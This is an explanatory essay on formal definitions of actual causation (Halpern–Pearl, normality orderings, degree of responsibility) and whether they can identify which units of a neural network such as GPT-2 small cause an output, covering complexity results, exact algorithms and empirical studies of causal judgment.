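The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons across its 12 layers. Suppose that each component has only one alternative value, such as zero. A researcher can test all 10,296 pairs of heads quickly, but testing the roughly 679 million pairs of neurons would take about eight days at 1,000 runs per second. There are 487,344 triples of heads and about 8.3 trillion triples of neurons, and testing the triples of neurons would take about 265 years at the same speed.

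These figures treat each neuron as a single variable for the whole prompt. If a neuron is instead a separate variable at each of 100 token positions, the number of pairs rises to about 6.8 trillion. The modified definition doubles the number of runs for pairs, because either member could be the frozen one. Capping the size of the witness also does not limit the values its variables can take. If each activation can take 65,536 values, every pair has more than four billion combinations of values.

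Without a cap, the relevant results come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", including whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition. Clause (b) of the updated definition requires a witness for which every check succeeds. Deciding whether such a witness exists is a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

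For a set of events, AC3 adds the requirement that no smaller set has a witness. The class D₁ᵖ contains questions about whether one thing exists and another does not, where a computer could quickly check any example of either. D₂ᵖ is the corresponding class one level up, where checking an example is hard. A question is complete for a class if it is as hard as any question in that class.

| Definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
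|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Causes are always single events |
| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved these results for the updated definition. The results hold even if every variable is either on or off, so allowing fewer values doesn't make the problem easier in this sense. In an appendix, Strobel and colleagues attribute the D₂ᵖ result to the modified definition, but the proof is for the updated one.

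Aleksandrowicz and colleagues also describe how to compute a degree of responsibility by repeatedly asking whether it is at least some value, which halves the range of possible values each time. For 36,864 neurons, 16 such questions are enough, but each is as hard as deciding whether the event is a cause.

All these results concern the worst case, and a fixed cap makes the modified definition easier to test. If the cause and the contingency together contain at most three variables, the number of sets to test grows only as the cube of the number of variables. A cap helps less with the updated definition, because clause (b) must hold for every subset of the variables in the causal process when that subset is fixed at its actual values. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables in the process, even if the contingency contains a single variable. The check is easy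 in a threshold readout, but most of a network does not have that structure.

### What exact computation achieves

For each minimal cause, Strobel and colleagues' algorithm also finds a smallest contingency. One of their examples is a network that gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. If the applicant's expenses were not high, the score would be 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only under a contingency. For this applicant, removing the negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure, and the score would stay above 0.5. Removing the negative cashflow while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value, "no", brings the score below 0.5.

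The algorithm uses branch and bound to avoid testing every combination. It takes candidate causes in order of size and changes their values. Every other feature can either follow its equation or stay frozen, and the algorithm initially leaves these choices open. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over all the remaining choices. If both bounds are on the high-risk side, no contingency can work and the algorithm drops the candidate. If both are on the low-risk side, it has found a witness. If they fall on different sides, it splits the problem into two cases for one undecided feature and repeats the calculation. After finding a witness, it keeps looking for a smaller one, and this search also gives the degree of responsibility.

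This makes the search much faster. With 20 features, the new algorithm took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 for exhaustive search. The new algorithm could also finish within the three-minute limit with 28 features, while exhaustive search could not with 22.

Most of the 115 completed runs had several minimal causes, but 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. The outcome counted as the same if the output stayed within 0.3 of its actual value, so a run could have no causes only if no combination of feature values moved the output further than that.

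A cap could also exclude many causes. Across the completed runs of the experiments, the algorithm found 10,885 minimal causes. Only 52 were single variables, and 59.4% had at most eight variables. A cap of eight on |X| + |Z| would therefore exclude at least 40% of the causes, and more if some of the smaller ones need contingencies. This percentage pools all the runs, so it mostly reflects predictions with very many causes. It also comes from causal models that were random graphs.

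Small causes were more common in the case study of the US food-assistance programme, where Strobel and colleagues trained a network to flag households whose benefits might contain an error. The network had 20 yes-or-no inputs, ten of which followed from the other ten under the programme's rules. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. The median number of causes per profile was 23, about a third of the causes were single features, and the median search took 4.6 seconds. The network was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%), so the causes explain its decisions, but we can learn little from them about actual benefit errors.

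The size of the network has little effect on running time here, because the variables are input features and the algorithm evaluates the network as a fixed function. With ten input features, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units raised the median time only from 3.9 to 4.4 seconds. If all 8,160 hidden units were variables in the search, there would be about 10³⁸⁹³ combinations, even with one alternative value for each. Strobel and colleagues also note that exact enumeration is no longer finite when variables are continuous. An analyst would first have to specify which interventions are admissible, and in a large network that choice largely determines which neurons are causes.

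Woydt and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the outcome not occurring, such as the bottle staying intact, and computes and stores the combinations of values compatible with that. Testing a candidate with a given contingency then takes one lookup in this set, however many alternative values the candidate has. In the worst case, the algorithm needs about 3ᵃ lookups, where a is the number of variables upstream of the outcome.

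For mechanisms with a suitably simple structure, such as AND and OR gates, a limit of s on the combined size of the cause and the contingency reduces the cost to the order of

aˢ × 2ˢ × p × D^Δ,

where p is the number of variables, D is the largest number of values a variable can take and Δ is the largest number of direct inputs to any variable. If s and Δ are fixed, the cost is polynomial. But Δ is large in a neural network. A feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 small reads a vector of 768 numbers, so if those are the variables and each has only two values, D^Δ is already about 10²³¹. Capping the size of the intervention leaves this factor unchanged. The paper gives cheaper methods for some mechanisms, including linear ones. An analyst could also run the network forward instead, but would then have to search over alternative values again.

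In practice, memory was the tighter limit. On a machine with 32 GB of memory, the algorithm finished all 390 test problems, which had up to 15 yes-or-no variables. It ran out of memory at 16, and each further variable doubles the storage for the exact sets. So exact methods currently handle models about the size of a short list of input features, or a network that the analyst has divided into a few dozen parts.

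### The count depends on the choice of variables

Dividing a network into fewer parts makes the search feasible, but it also changes the size of each contingency, which is what the cap limits. If each neuron in a layer of GPT-2 small is a variable, a contingency that resets the whole layer has size 3,072. If the layer is a single vector-valued variable, the same intervention has size 1.

How the analyst groups units into variables can change the result for the early unit with 1,000 routes, even though the weights and activations stay the same. Under the modified definition, its degree was 1/302. If the analyst groups the 500 later units that would have risen into one variable and the other 500 into another, the tester needs to freeze only one variable, and the degree rises to 1/2. If all 1,000 form a single variable, the early unit is not a cause, because freezing that variable blocks the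 unit's whole effect and leaving it free lets the effects cancel.

Adding variables can also change the score. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues compare two models of the rock-throwing example. In the simpler one, which has variables only for the throws and the bottle, both throws are causes under the updated definition, each with degree 1/2. The other model also has variables for whether each rock hits, so the tester can freeze Billy's miss without changing any value. Suzy's throw then has degree 1 and Billy's has degree 0. The second model is clearly better for the bottle because it includes which rock hit first. It is harder to say which way of dividing a layer into variables is better in the same sense.

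An analyst can also change what the variables measure without changing how many there are. In the eleven-unit readout, each unit's activation has degree 1/6. If the activations are instead described by their sum and ten differences between units, the sum is a but-for cause with degree 1, and the differences have degree 0 because the readout depends only on the sum.

This is a realistic choice for transformers. In many recent models, an engineer could rotate the vector that passes between layers, adjust the surrounding weights to match and leave every output unchanged, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes for counting. There is more reason to treat individual feed-forward neurons as the variables, because the activation function acts on each of them separately. But that does not settle whether to count neurons, heads or whole layers, and a cap of three means something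 different for each.

### An extreme change counts as one change

The number of variables changed also doesn't measure how far each one moves. In the eleven-unit readout, k was 5 because each unit could only be on or off. If a unit's contribution can fall to −4, the tester can set one other unit to −4, which lowers the sum from 11 to 6. Turning off the candidate then stops the readout, so k is 1 and the degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. If contributions can fall to −5, setting any single unit to −5 stops the readout, so every unit becomes a but-for cause with degree 1.

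The same construction works in a language model. Suppose the tester can lower one entry of the last internal vector until token A is barely ahead of token B. With the entry held there, any neuron with a contrast value that lowers A's lead by slightly more than the remaining margin is a cause under the updated definition, with k = 1. Clause (b) holds because undoing the contingency restores A's full lead. If a neuron has a smooth effect on the lead, changing its value in one direction or the other can usually lower the lead. So if the model allows a wide, finely graded range of values, a cap of one excludes few of the neurons that an unlimited contingency would admit, though the contingency may require a value that the network never produces on ordinary inputs.

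In 2023 Stanislav Fort found that controlling a small number of a language model's activations was enough to steer many of its later outputs, which was early evidence that large effects need few variables.

A natural response is to measure the distance that a contingency moves the network instead of counting variables. Consider three contingencies for the same unit in the eleven-unit readout, each of which lowers the sum by 5:

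| Contingency | Variables changed | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| One other unit goes from 1 to −4 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Five other units go from 1 to 0 | 5 | 2.24 |
| All ten other units go from 1 to 0.5 | 10 | 1.58 |

The two measures rank the contingencies in opposite orders. Euclidean distance penalises the extreme value, but it favours slight changes to a great many units, which a cap on size was meant to exclude. It does solve two of the earlier problems, because the distance stays the same when units are merged into a vector or the axes are rotated.

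Unlike a count of variables, distance depends on the scale of each unit. If an engineer halves the incoming weights and the bias of a rectified unit and doubles its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but every change to that unit is now half as large. The analyst therefore needs a common scale, such as how much each unit usually varies. Under the modified definition, every variable in the contingency also stays at its actual value, so its distance from the actual run is always zero. The analyst would have to measure from the value the variable would have taken if the analyst had not held it fixed.

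Measuring a contingency's size by the sum of its absolute changes instead gives 5 for all three contingencies in the table. In a threshold readout with finely graded contributions, the smallest total needed is just over the margin minus the largest drop the candidate could produce alone. Scoring units by this total therefore ranks them by how far each could lower the readout's sum alone. Researchers who change one component at a time already measure something close to that, so in this simple case the contingency adds little.

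Distance, like a count, also doesn't measure how unusual the resulting state is. Suppose that one unit is on for nearly every input, another is off for nearly every input, and both have an activation of 1 on this prompt. Turning off the first produces an unusual state, while turning off the second restores the usual one, but the two changes have the same size by either measure.

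## How does a normality ordering decide which contingencies count?

When people ask what caused an event, they tend to imagine something unusual replaced by something usual, and rarely the reverse. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed this in 1986, and in 2008 Halpern used it to restrict contingencies. A normality ordering ranks worlds by how normal they are, and a witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual world. The number of changed variables and the distance they move cannot express this preference for normal worlds.

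### Same equations, different judgments

The argument for an ordering starts from a case called bogus prevention. An assassin plans to put lethal poison in a victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison to neutralise.

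Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then VS = max(1 − A, B). The equation for the dry forest, where either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, was FF = max(L, MD). The two equations have the same form, with the absence of poison in place of the lightning and the antidote in place of the match. In each story, both sufficient conditions are present. So a definition based only on the equations has to treat the antidote the same way as the match.

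The updated definition counts the antidote as a cause, because the victim's survival depends on it in the contingency where the assassin does add poison. The modified definition counts it as part of a cause, because the victim dies only if both variables change. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism and argue that no definition based on structural equations alone can avoid it.

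Halpern and Pearl had already suggested ignoring contingencies that are too far-fetched. Halpern shows that a fixed list of these would not work, because which contingencies are reasonable depends on what actually happened. In his example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him, so Billy stays sick. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so all 100 failures to treat are but-for causes. If we excluded the contingency in which doctor 2, who was not assigned to Billy, treats him, then doctor 2's failure would not count as a cause even in a case where doctor 2 was assigned and forgot.

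### From ranks to a partial order

Halpern's 2008 proposal gives each world a rank, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. In the hospital example, a world where no doctor is assigned and none treats Billy has rank 0. If a doctor is assigned and treats him, the rank is 1. If a doctor is assigned and nobody treats him, it is 2, and if a doctor who was not assigned treats him, it is 3. The witness for the assigned doctor has rank 1, so it counts because it is more normal than the actual world, which has rank 2. The witness for any other doctor has rank 3 and does not count. If doctor 2 had been assigned, doctor 2's witness would have counted under the same ranking.

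Halpern considered admitting only witnesses that are strictly more normal than the actual world. He decided against it because, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, the strict rule would imply that no voter was a cause of the victory.

However, allowing ties causes a problem in bogus prevention. Halpern's example ranking gives rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world contains only the antidote and the witness contains only the poison, so both have rank 1 and are equally normal. The antidote therefore still counts as a cause, although Halpern concludes that it doesn't. He could fix this by ranking the poison-only world as less normal than the antidote-only world, but Halpern and Hitchcock later found that ordering unnatural.

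The normality ordering is a partial preorder, written ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Two worlds can be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. Incomparability differs from a tie because a witness counts if it ties with the actual world but not if the two are incomparable.

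A causal model together with such an ordering is an extended causal model. In an extended model, X = x is a cause of the outcome if it meets the updated definition with a witness that also satisfies

s(X ← x′, W ← w, u) ⪰ s(u).

The left side is the world that results from the intervention in context u, and the right side is the actual world. The ordering affects only which witnesses count, and the equations alone still determine what would happen under each intervention.

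The ordering draws on the related ideas of defaults, typicality and normality. A default is what we assume when we have no further information, such as that a particular bird can fly. Saying that flying is typical of birds means that it is characteristic of them as a kind, as well as common among them. Normality can be descriptive, covering what usually happens, or prescriptive, covering what morality, law or an institution's policy requires and how a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. In their formal account, Halpern and Hitchcock apply "default" and "typical" to single variables and "normal" to whole worlds.

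They offer a rough rule for ranking worlds by how typical their variables' values are. One world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value. If each world has the more typical value for some variable, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them.

This rule gives the intended result in bogus prevention. People don't typically put poison or an antidote in coffee, so A and B both default to 0.

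| World | Poison | Antidote | Does the victim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Absent (typical) | Present (atypical) | Yes |
| Witness | Present (atypical) | Absent (typical) | No |

Each world is more typical than the other in one respect, so neither is at least as normal as the other and the witness does not count. The victim dies only when there is poison and no antidote, so there is no other witness and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint is not a cause either, because its only witness is the same world. The victim's survival therefore has no cause in this model, a result Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive. In the forest fire example, the lightning and the match are both atypical. The world without either is more normal than the actual one, so both still count as causes of the fire.

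### Removing causes and ranking them

So far the ordering has only filtered out causes that have no sufficiently normal witness. Halpern and Hitchcock also use it to rank causes by how normal their best witnesses are, where a witness is best if no other witness for the same cause is more normal. They expect people to be more willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal than those of its rivals. Unlike the degree of responsibility, this ranking ignores how many variables the tester has to change.

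Their example of unwatered flowers shows how the filter and the grade can give different results. While a homeowner is on holiday in hot weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The equation for the flowers' death is D = H × (1 − W), where H = 1 means hot weather and W = 1 means watering. Heat and the lack of watering are both but-for causes. The witness for the heat is a world with cool weather and no watering, and the witness for the neighbour's omission is a world with hot weather and watering.

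Philosophers agree about these dependencies but disagree about whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes, while Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causes. Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status, and McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock represent each position by a different normality ordering of the same worlds.

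| Position | How normal is the world with watering? | Status of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Less normal than the actual world | Removed by the filter |
| Omissions are secondary causes | At least as normal as the actual world, but less normal than the cool world | A cause with a lower grade than the heat |
| Omissions are full causes | As normal as the cool world | A cause with the same grade as the heat |
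| It depends on the neighbour's duty | At least as normal as the actual world only if the neighbour had a duty to water | A cause only if there was a duty |

If omissions are always full causes, everyone else in the neighbourhood who failed to water the flowers is a cause too. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that someone with this view might also rank the watering world only slightly below the cool one. But a partial preorder can't represent how far one world ranks below another.

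The choice between filter and grade also matters in an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A philosophy department allows its administrative assistants to take pens from the receptionist's desk, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith take the last two pens, so the receptionist can't write down an important message. Both acts are but-for causes. Participants rated their agreement that the professor caused the problem, and that the assistant did, on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to 3 (complete agreement). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

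Halpern and Hitchcock use the grade to explain the difference, since a world in which the professor takes no pen is more normal than one in which the assistant takes none. But assistants typically take pens, so the witness for the assistant is also less normal than the actual world. If we apply the filter, the assistant doesn't count as a cause at all, rather than counting as a weaker one. The negative rating fits this stricter result, though it doesn't show that participants were applying a filter.

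Using the grade without the filter would keep more of the standard philosophical view. A fire needs oxygen as well as a lit match, but people name the match as the cause. Lewis thought such selections have nothing to do with what the causes are, and Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions. The grade alone would keep oxygen as a low-ranked cause. The filter removes it because a world without oxygen is less normal than the actual one. If the fire starts in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the filter keeps oxygen as a cause.

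The grade can also favour events close to the outcome. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version of an Irish case from 1877, a match aboard a ship ignites some rum, the ship burns, its insurer loses money, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The death depends on the insurer's loss as long as the executive was unstable, but it depends on the match only if there was also rum near the match, other flammable material near the rum and an insurance policy on the ship. The witness for the loss can leave out these extra unusual conditions, so it is more normal than the witness for the match. If units in a network are off by default and every step of a computation needs other active units, the grade will rank a late unit above the early units that activated it.

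### The filter in a small network

We can apply the filter to the earlier readout, which fires at a sum of 10 and receives contributions of 5 from a, 5 from b and 1 from c. Suppose 0 is the default for every unit and values closer to 0 are more typical. We leave out the earlier layers for now, so no equation links a, b and c to one another.

The silent unit d was a cause only because its contribution could have fallen from 0 to −2. That change moves d away from its default, so the witness world is less typical in at least one respect. Moving other units closer to 0 could make the witness world incomparable with the actual world, but never more normal. The filter therefore removes d. It would also remove d if its actual contribution were −0.5, because d could again lower the sum only by moving further from 0.

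The small contributor c still counts as a cause, because its witness lowers c from 1 to 0 and b from 5 to 4.5, and both changes are towards the default. In general, for a readout with a positive threshold and contributions that vary smoothly, this filter keeps the units with positive contributions and removes the rest. This improves on the updated definition alone, because the list of causes now depends on which units contributed positively to the outcome on this input. But if positive and negative contributions are equally common, about half the units still count as causes, including those with tiny contributions.

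The grade doesn't help much with the tiny contributors, even though a contributes five times as much as c. One of c's best witnesses has a = 5, b = 4 and c = 0. The best witnesses for a have a = 0, which is more typical, but b and c must still add up to at least 5 for the readout to fire when a is restored to 5. At least one of them is therefore less typical than in c's witness. This makes the two worlds incomparable, so the ordering does not establish that a is the better cause.

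Ranking contingencies that change different variables would require comparing those variables, such as how abnormal it is for a to be at 5 compared with b being at 5. Halpern and Hitchcock mostly avoid such comparisons, but they make one in a legal example where Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law ranks carelessness, negligence and malice in increasing order of seriousness, so Anne's negligence is the better cause if Bob was careless, and Bob's act is the better cause if he was malicious. There is no similarly familiar standard for ranking the activations of two neurons.

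The result also depends heavily on the defaults. The readout with eleven equal units needs only six of them on to fire, and all eleven are on. If off is the default, every unit is a cause, because each witness only turns units off. If the units are on for almost every input, so that on is the default, the filter removes every witness and the firing has no cause.

### Variables with equations of their own

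Most variables in a network depend on other variables, so we also have to decide whether it is normal for a variable to depart from its equation. Halpern and Hitchcock face this problem in a variant of bogus prevention. Two bodyguards want to appear to have foiled a poisoning. The first adds an antidote to the drink, the second adds poison only if the antidote is already there, and the victim survives. If A = 1 means that the antidote is added, P = 1 that the poison is added, and VS = 1 that the victim survives, the equations are P = A and VS = max(A, 1 − P).

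The updated definition counts the antidote as a cause, because we can hold P at 1 (poison added) and set A to 0 (no antidote). Many people reject this, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. If 0 is simply the default for both variables, the normality filter does not exclude this witness, since its value of A is more typical than the actual one and its value of P is the same. Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank the ways in which P can depend on A. It is most typical for the second bodyguard never to add poison, less typical for him to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for him to add it regardless. In the witness he adds poison without the antidote, which only a murderous bodyguard would do. The witness is therefore more typical than the actual world in its value of A but less typical in the bodyguard's behavior, so the two worlds are incomparable and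 the antidote is not a cause.

More generally, they assume that variables typically follow their equations unless there is reason to think otherwise. This would restrict how a tester can freeze units. In the earlier example, an early unit became a cause under the modified definition only when the tester froze 500 of the 1,000 later units it fed. Each frozen unit departs from its equation, as the second bodyguard does when he adds poison without waiting for the antidote. If such departures are atypical, the filter excludes the witness, and the early unit is no longer a cause.

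But the same rule could exclude witnesses that the definitions depend on. In the original poisoning, the first assassin counted as a cause because the tester could hold the backup's act at 0. This violates the backup's equation, since she was ready and would have acted if the first assassin hadn't. Halpern and Hitchcock make an exception here and treat it as typical that nobody poisons the drink. Without the exception, the updated definition still allows the witness in which the backup was never ready, where every variable follows its equation. The modified definition allows no such witness for the first assassin alone, so the smallest cause would be his act together with the backup's readiness.

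Beckers and Vennekens (2015) give a harder case in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*. Event A is rare and always produces C. The effect E occurs if C does or if A does not. In fact, A, C and E all occur. E depends on C, since preventing C while A still occurs would prevent E. But the filter excludes this witness because C is absent when its equation requires it to be present. Removing A as well would satisfy the equation, but then E would occur anyway. C is therefore not counted as a cause of E, which they call absurd.

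This is a serious difficulty for any network with more than one hidden layer. Overwriting a unit beyond the first layer while leaving everything before it alone always breaks that unit's equation. If the ordering counts this as abnormal, the filter will remove many but-for causes. Beckers and Vennekens propose assessing the effect of intervening on the cause separately from how normal it was for the cause to occur. For a network, this means that the candidate's own broken equation should not count against a witness. The analyst must still decide whether broken equations in the contingency should count against it.

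### Does this make causation subjective?

People disagree about what is normal, and some norms are social conventions or moral values. Critics worry that an account based on norms would make causation subjective, value-laden and dependent on context. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation has these features, but deny that this is a problem. They argue that once we have chosen suitable variables, there is an objectively correct set of equations linking them. Actual causation is a more specialised notion, and they think we should not expect it to be objective.

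Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people use claims about actual causes to identify good targets for corrective action, which is a reason to build norms into the ordering. A professor who breaks a rule is a better target than an assistant who follows it. The choice of defaults is not arbitrary, since a lawyer who relied on one would have to defend it. Someone who rejects evaluative norms can use the starting state of a physical system as its default.

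This reply depends on keeping the equations and the ordering separate, but Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, argues that a single kind of model can unify them if they satisfy two constraints. In a network, the two are at least easy to separate in practice. Anyone with the weights can check what happens when a unit changes, and the result doesn't depend on which defaults they choose. But people who choose different defaults may disagree about which units to call causes, so a reported list of causes is incomplete without the defaults.

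### Could a better model replace the defaults?

A different objection is that defaults are unnecessary. In *Cause without Default*, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that the cases used to support defaults rest on poorly chosen models. They attribute the influence of norms on causal judgments to a more general bias in how people think about alternatives, which a theory of causation need not include. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticises the arguments that Halpern and others give for adding a normality ordering.

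Bogus prevention gives this objection some support. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge in a footnote that adding a variable PN, for whether the antidote actually neutralises any poison, solves the case. The equations become PN = A × B and VS = max(1 − A, PN). Under the old contingency, in which the assassin adds poison, clause (b) of the updated definition requires the victim to survive with the antidote in place even if PN is held at its actual value, 0. The victim dies, so the antidote is not a cause, for the same reason that the backup's readiness was not a cause in the original poisoning. Halpern and Hitchcock say that this solution is arguably preferable to their own.

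A modeller is free to add such a variable to the model of a story, but whether a network contains one is a factual question. The network may have an internal unit that becomes active only when one signal suppresses another, in which case a model that includes this unit can distinguish real suppression from bogus prevention without any defaults. But the network may instead combine the two signals directly in its output, with no intermediate unit to add. Two such networks with the same equation would then have the same causes, and only information from outside the equations could distinguish them.

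More recent work still uses defaults. In *How to trace a causal process*, Gallow (2023) proposes rules for following the consequences of a cause from one event to the next. The rules rely on a prior distinction between default states and departures from them.

### Do the results match ordinary judgments?

The case for a normality ordering rests largely on what people say about examples, so the ordering should also predict what they say about new ones. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose tested this in *Following the FAD* with a story about Lauren and Jane, whose company has a computer that crashes if two people log in at the same time. Company policy lets Lauren log in but not Jane. Both log in, and the computer crashes.

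Both logins are but-for causes, and Livengood and colleagues argue that both should also pass the filter. Jane broke a rule, so a world in which she doesn't log in is more normal. Lauren was allowed to log in but did not have to, so a world in which she doesn't is no less normal than the actual one. But when 72 people rated their agreement that each woman caused the crash, from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral, the average was 5.21 for Jane and 2.42 for Lauren. The grade can explain why Jane scored higher, but not why people rejected the claim about Lauren.

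A defender could say that logging in is Lauren's default, so the filter removes her. Livengood and colleagues reply with a version of the story that does not mention the policy. In that version neither woman has a special default, so both should count as causes. The 71 people who read it gave each woman an average rating of 2.70. Removing the policy hardly changed Lauren's rating but lowered Jane's by about 2.5 points. So the policy mainly raised Jane's rating, whereas the defender assumes that it lowered Lauren's.

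The pens story gave a somewhat different pattern. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated Knobe and Fraser's experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the assistant scored an average of 2.51. In a version where the professor was also allowed to take a pen, the assistant's average rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed. We would expect this if people compare candidate causes with one another, as the grade assumes. But both people in that version scored below the neutral point, even though both were but-for causes.

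A defender could also treat the unstable computer as the abnormal factor once the policy is gone. But Livengood and colleagues warn against adjusting the defaults after seeing each result, because the theory will then fit almost anything. They recommend dropping typicality and relying on injunctive norms, which concern what people are supposed to do. This is hard to apply to networks, because no policy governs when a neuron may be active. The closest equivalent is probably a norm of proper functioning, like those for hearts and engines, and a researcher would need to know what a neuron is for before applying such a norm. However, a poor fit with ordinary judgments matters less for networks, since few people have prior opinions about which neuron caused an output.

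### What an ordering without numbers leaves out

Beckers and Vennekens agree that normality affects causal judgments, but object to representing it by a single ranking without probabilities. In the pens story, professors often take pens although they are not supposed to, so their taking a pen is statistically normal but prescriptively abnormal. A single ranking has to merge these two senses of normality.

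They also describe a contest in which you win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If it doesn't, you get up to 100 more throws and win only if none of them lands on 1. Your first throw lands on 1, so you win. That throw surely caused the win, because if it had landed on any other number, your chance of winning would have been 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

The filter gives the opposite result. In any world where the first throw does not land on 1 and you lose, some later throw must land on 1. The first throw is then more typical than in the actual world, but the later throw is less typical. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule treats the two worlds as incomparable, so the witness does not count. In the only world more normal than the actual one, all 100 later throws avoid 1 and you still win. The first throw therefore has no admissible witness, and the filter excludes an obvious cause because of the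 same incomparability that correctly excluded the antidote.

Dropping the filter and keeping the grade would not fully solve this. The best witness is the world in which you lose on the next throw, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but all the losing worlds together have a probability of almost 0.9. Ranking a cause by its best witness therefore understates its importance when it has many witnesses that are each unlikely. In a network with finely graded activations, any single world is extremely unlikely, so the same problem could affect nearly every unit.

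The filter also implies that typical events are almost never causes. If the first throw wins the car on any number from 1 to 6, a winning first throw is typical, with a probability of 0.6. Changing that result would make the world less normal, so the throw is not a cause of the win. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar worry about a dam that holds during abnormally heavy rain and saves a town. Dams typically hold, so the filter seems to imply that the dam did not save the town. They reply that what is typical for the dam may depend on the rain, and that it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such a storm. This reply works because the rain was abnormal, but nothing about the die is. The reply also would not help with the eleven units that are on for nearly every input, unless something unusual about this input made it typical for them to be off.

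Beckers and Vennekens use probabilities for what usually happens and separate norms for what ought to happen, so that a less normal witness gets less weight rather than none.

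## Can a normality ordering be written down for millions of variables?

The stories used to illustrate normality orderings have a handful of variables, so a modeller can rank the relevant worlds by hand. But n two-valued variables give 2ⁿ worlds. Five variables give 32 worlds, which can be strictly ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. For 50 variables, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, estimate that an explicit ordering would take roughly 50 × 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 7 petabytes. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which give about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ worlds even if each neuron can only be on or off. Treating each neuron as a separate variable at each of 100 token positions gives 3.7 million variables.

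Halpern and Hitchcock were concerned with people rather than networks. They looked for a short description that determines the whole ordering, because no doctor or juror could hold such an ordering in mind.

### Building the ordering from single variables

Halpern and Hitchcock adapted the Bayesian network, which stores a probability distribution as one small table per variable. Each table gives the probability of each of the variable's values for every setting of its parents, the variables that appear in its equation. They replaced the probabilities with plausibility values, which don't have to be numbers. The modeller only ranks these values, and may leave some pairs incomparable. For n binary variables with at most k parents each, the tables need on the order of n × 2ᵏ entries.

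For the dry forest, where either lightning (L) or a dropped match (MD) is enough to start the fire (FF), the modeller needs only three lines:

- FF = max(L, MD)
- Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1)
- Pl(MD = 0) > Pl(MD = 1)

Pl stands for plausibility, so the last two lines mean that lightning and dropped matches are atypical. Two default rules supply the rest of the ordering. Under the first, Normal Causality, a variable typically follows its equation, and all departures from it are equally atypical. Under the second, Minimality, the plausibility values of different variables are incomparable unless the modeller explicitly compares them.

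Each world then has a list of plausibility values, one per variable. One world is at least as normal as another if we can pair the entries in their lists so that each entry in the first is at least as high as its partner in the second. For example, a world where the match alone starts a fire is more normal than the actual world, where lightning also strikes. It is also more normal than a world where the match drops and nothing burns, because that world violates the equation for the fire. But the match-only world is incomparable with a world where lightning alone starts the fire. A modeller who considers arson more abnormal than lightning can add the single line Pl(MD = 0) > Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1) > Pl(MD = 1). The lightning-only world is then more normal than the match-only world.

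The pairing has to be one-to-one, although Halpern and Hitchcock's published rule does not require this. If two entries may share a partner, the last ordering ties a world with lightning and a fire with a world where nothing happens, because the absence of arson is typical enough to match both the absence of arson and the absence of lightning. The mistake would matter more in a network whose neurons all share one scale, since a single neuron with a highly typical value could make a world count as normal whatever the other neurons did.

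### What a network would need

With this method, storage is no longer the main obstacle, because a formula can replace a full table. For a neuron that takes 768 numbers as input, that table would have at least 2⁷⁶⁸ rows. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of an election with 11 voters, "at least six votes" replaces 2,048 rows. A network's weights already define such formulas, so Normal Causality gives us most of the ordering without further work.

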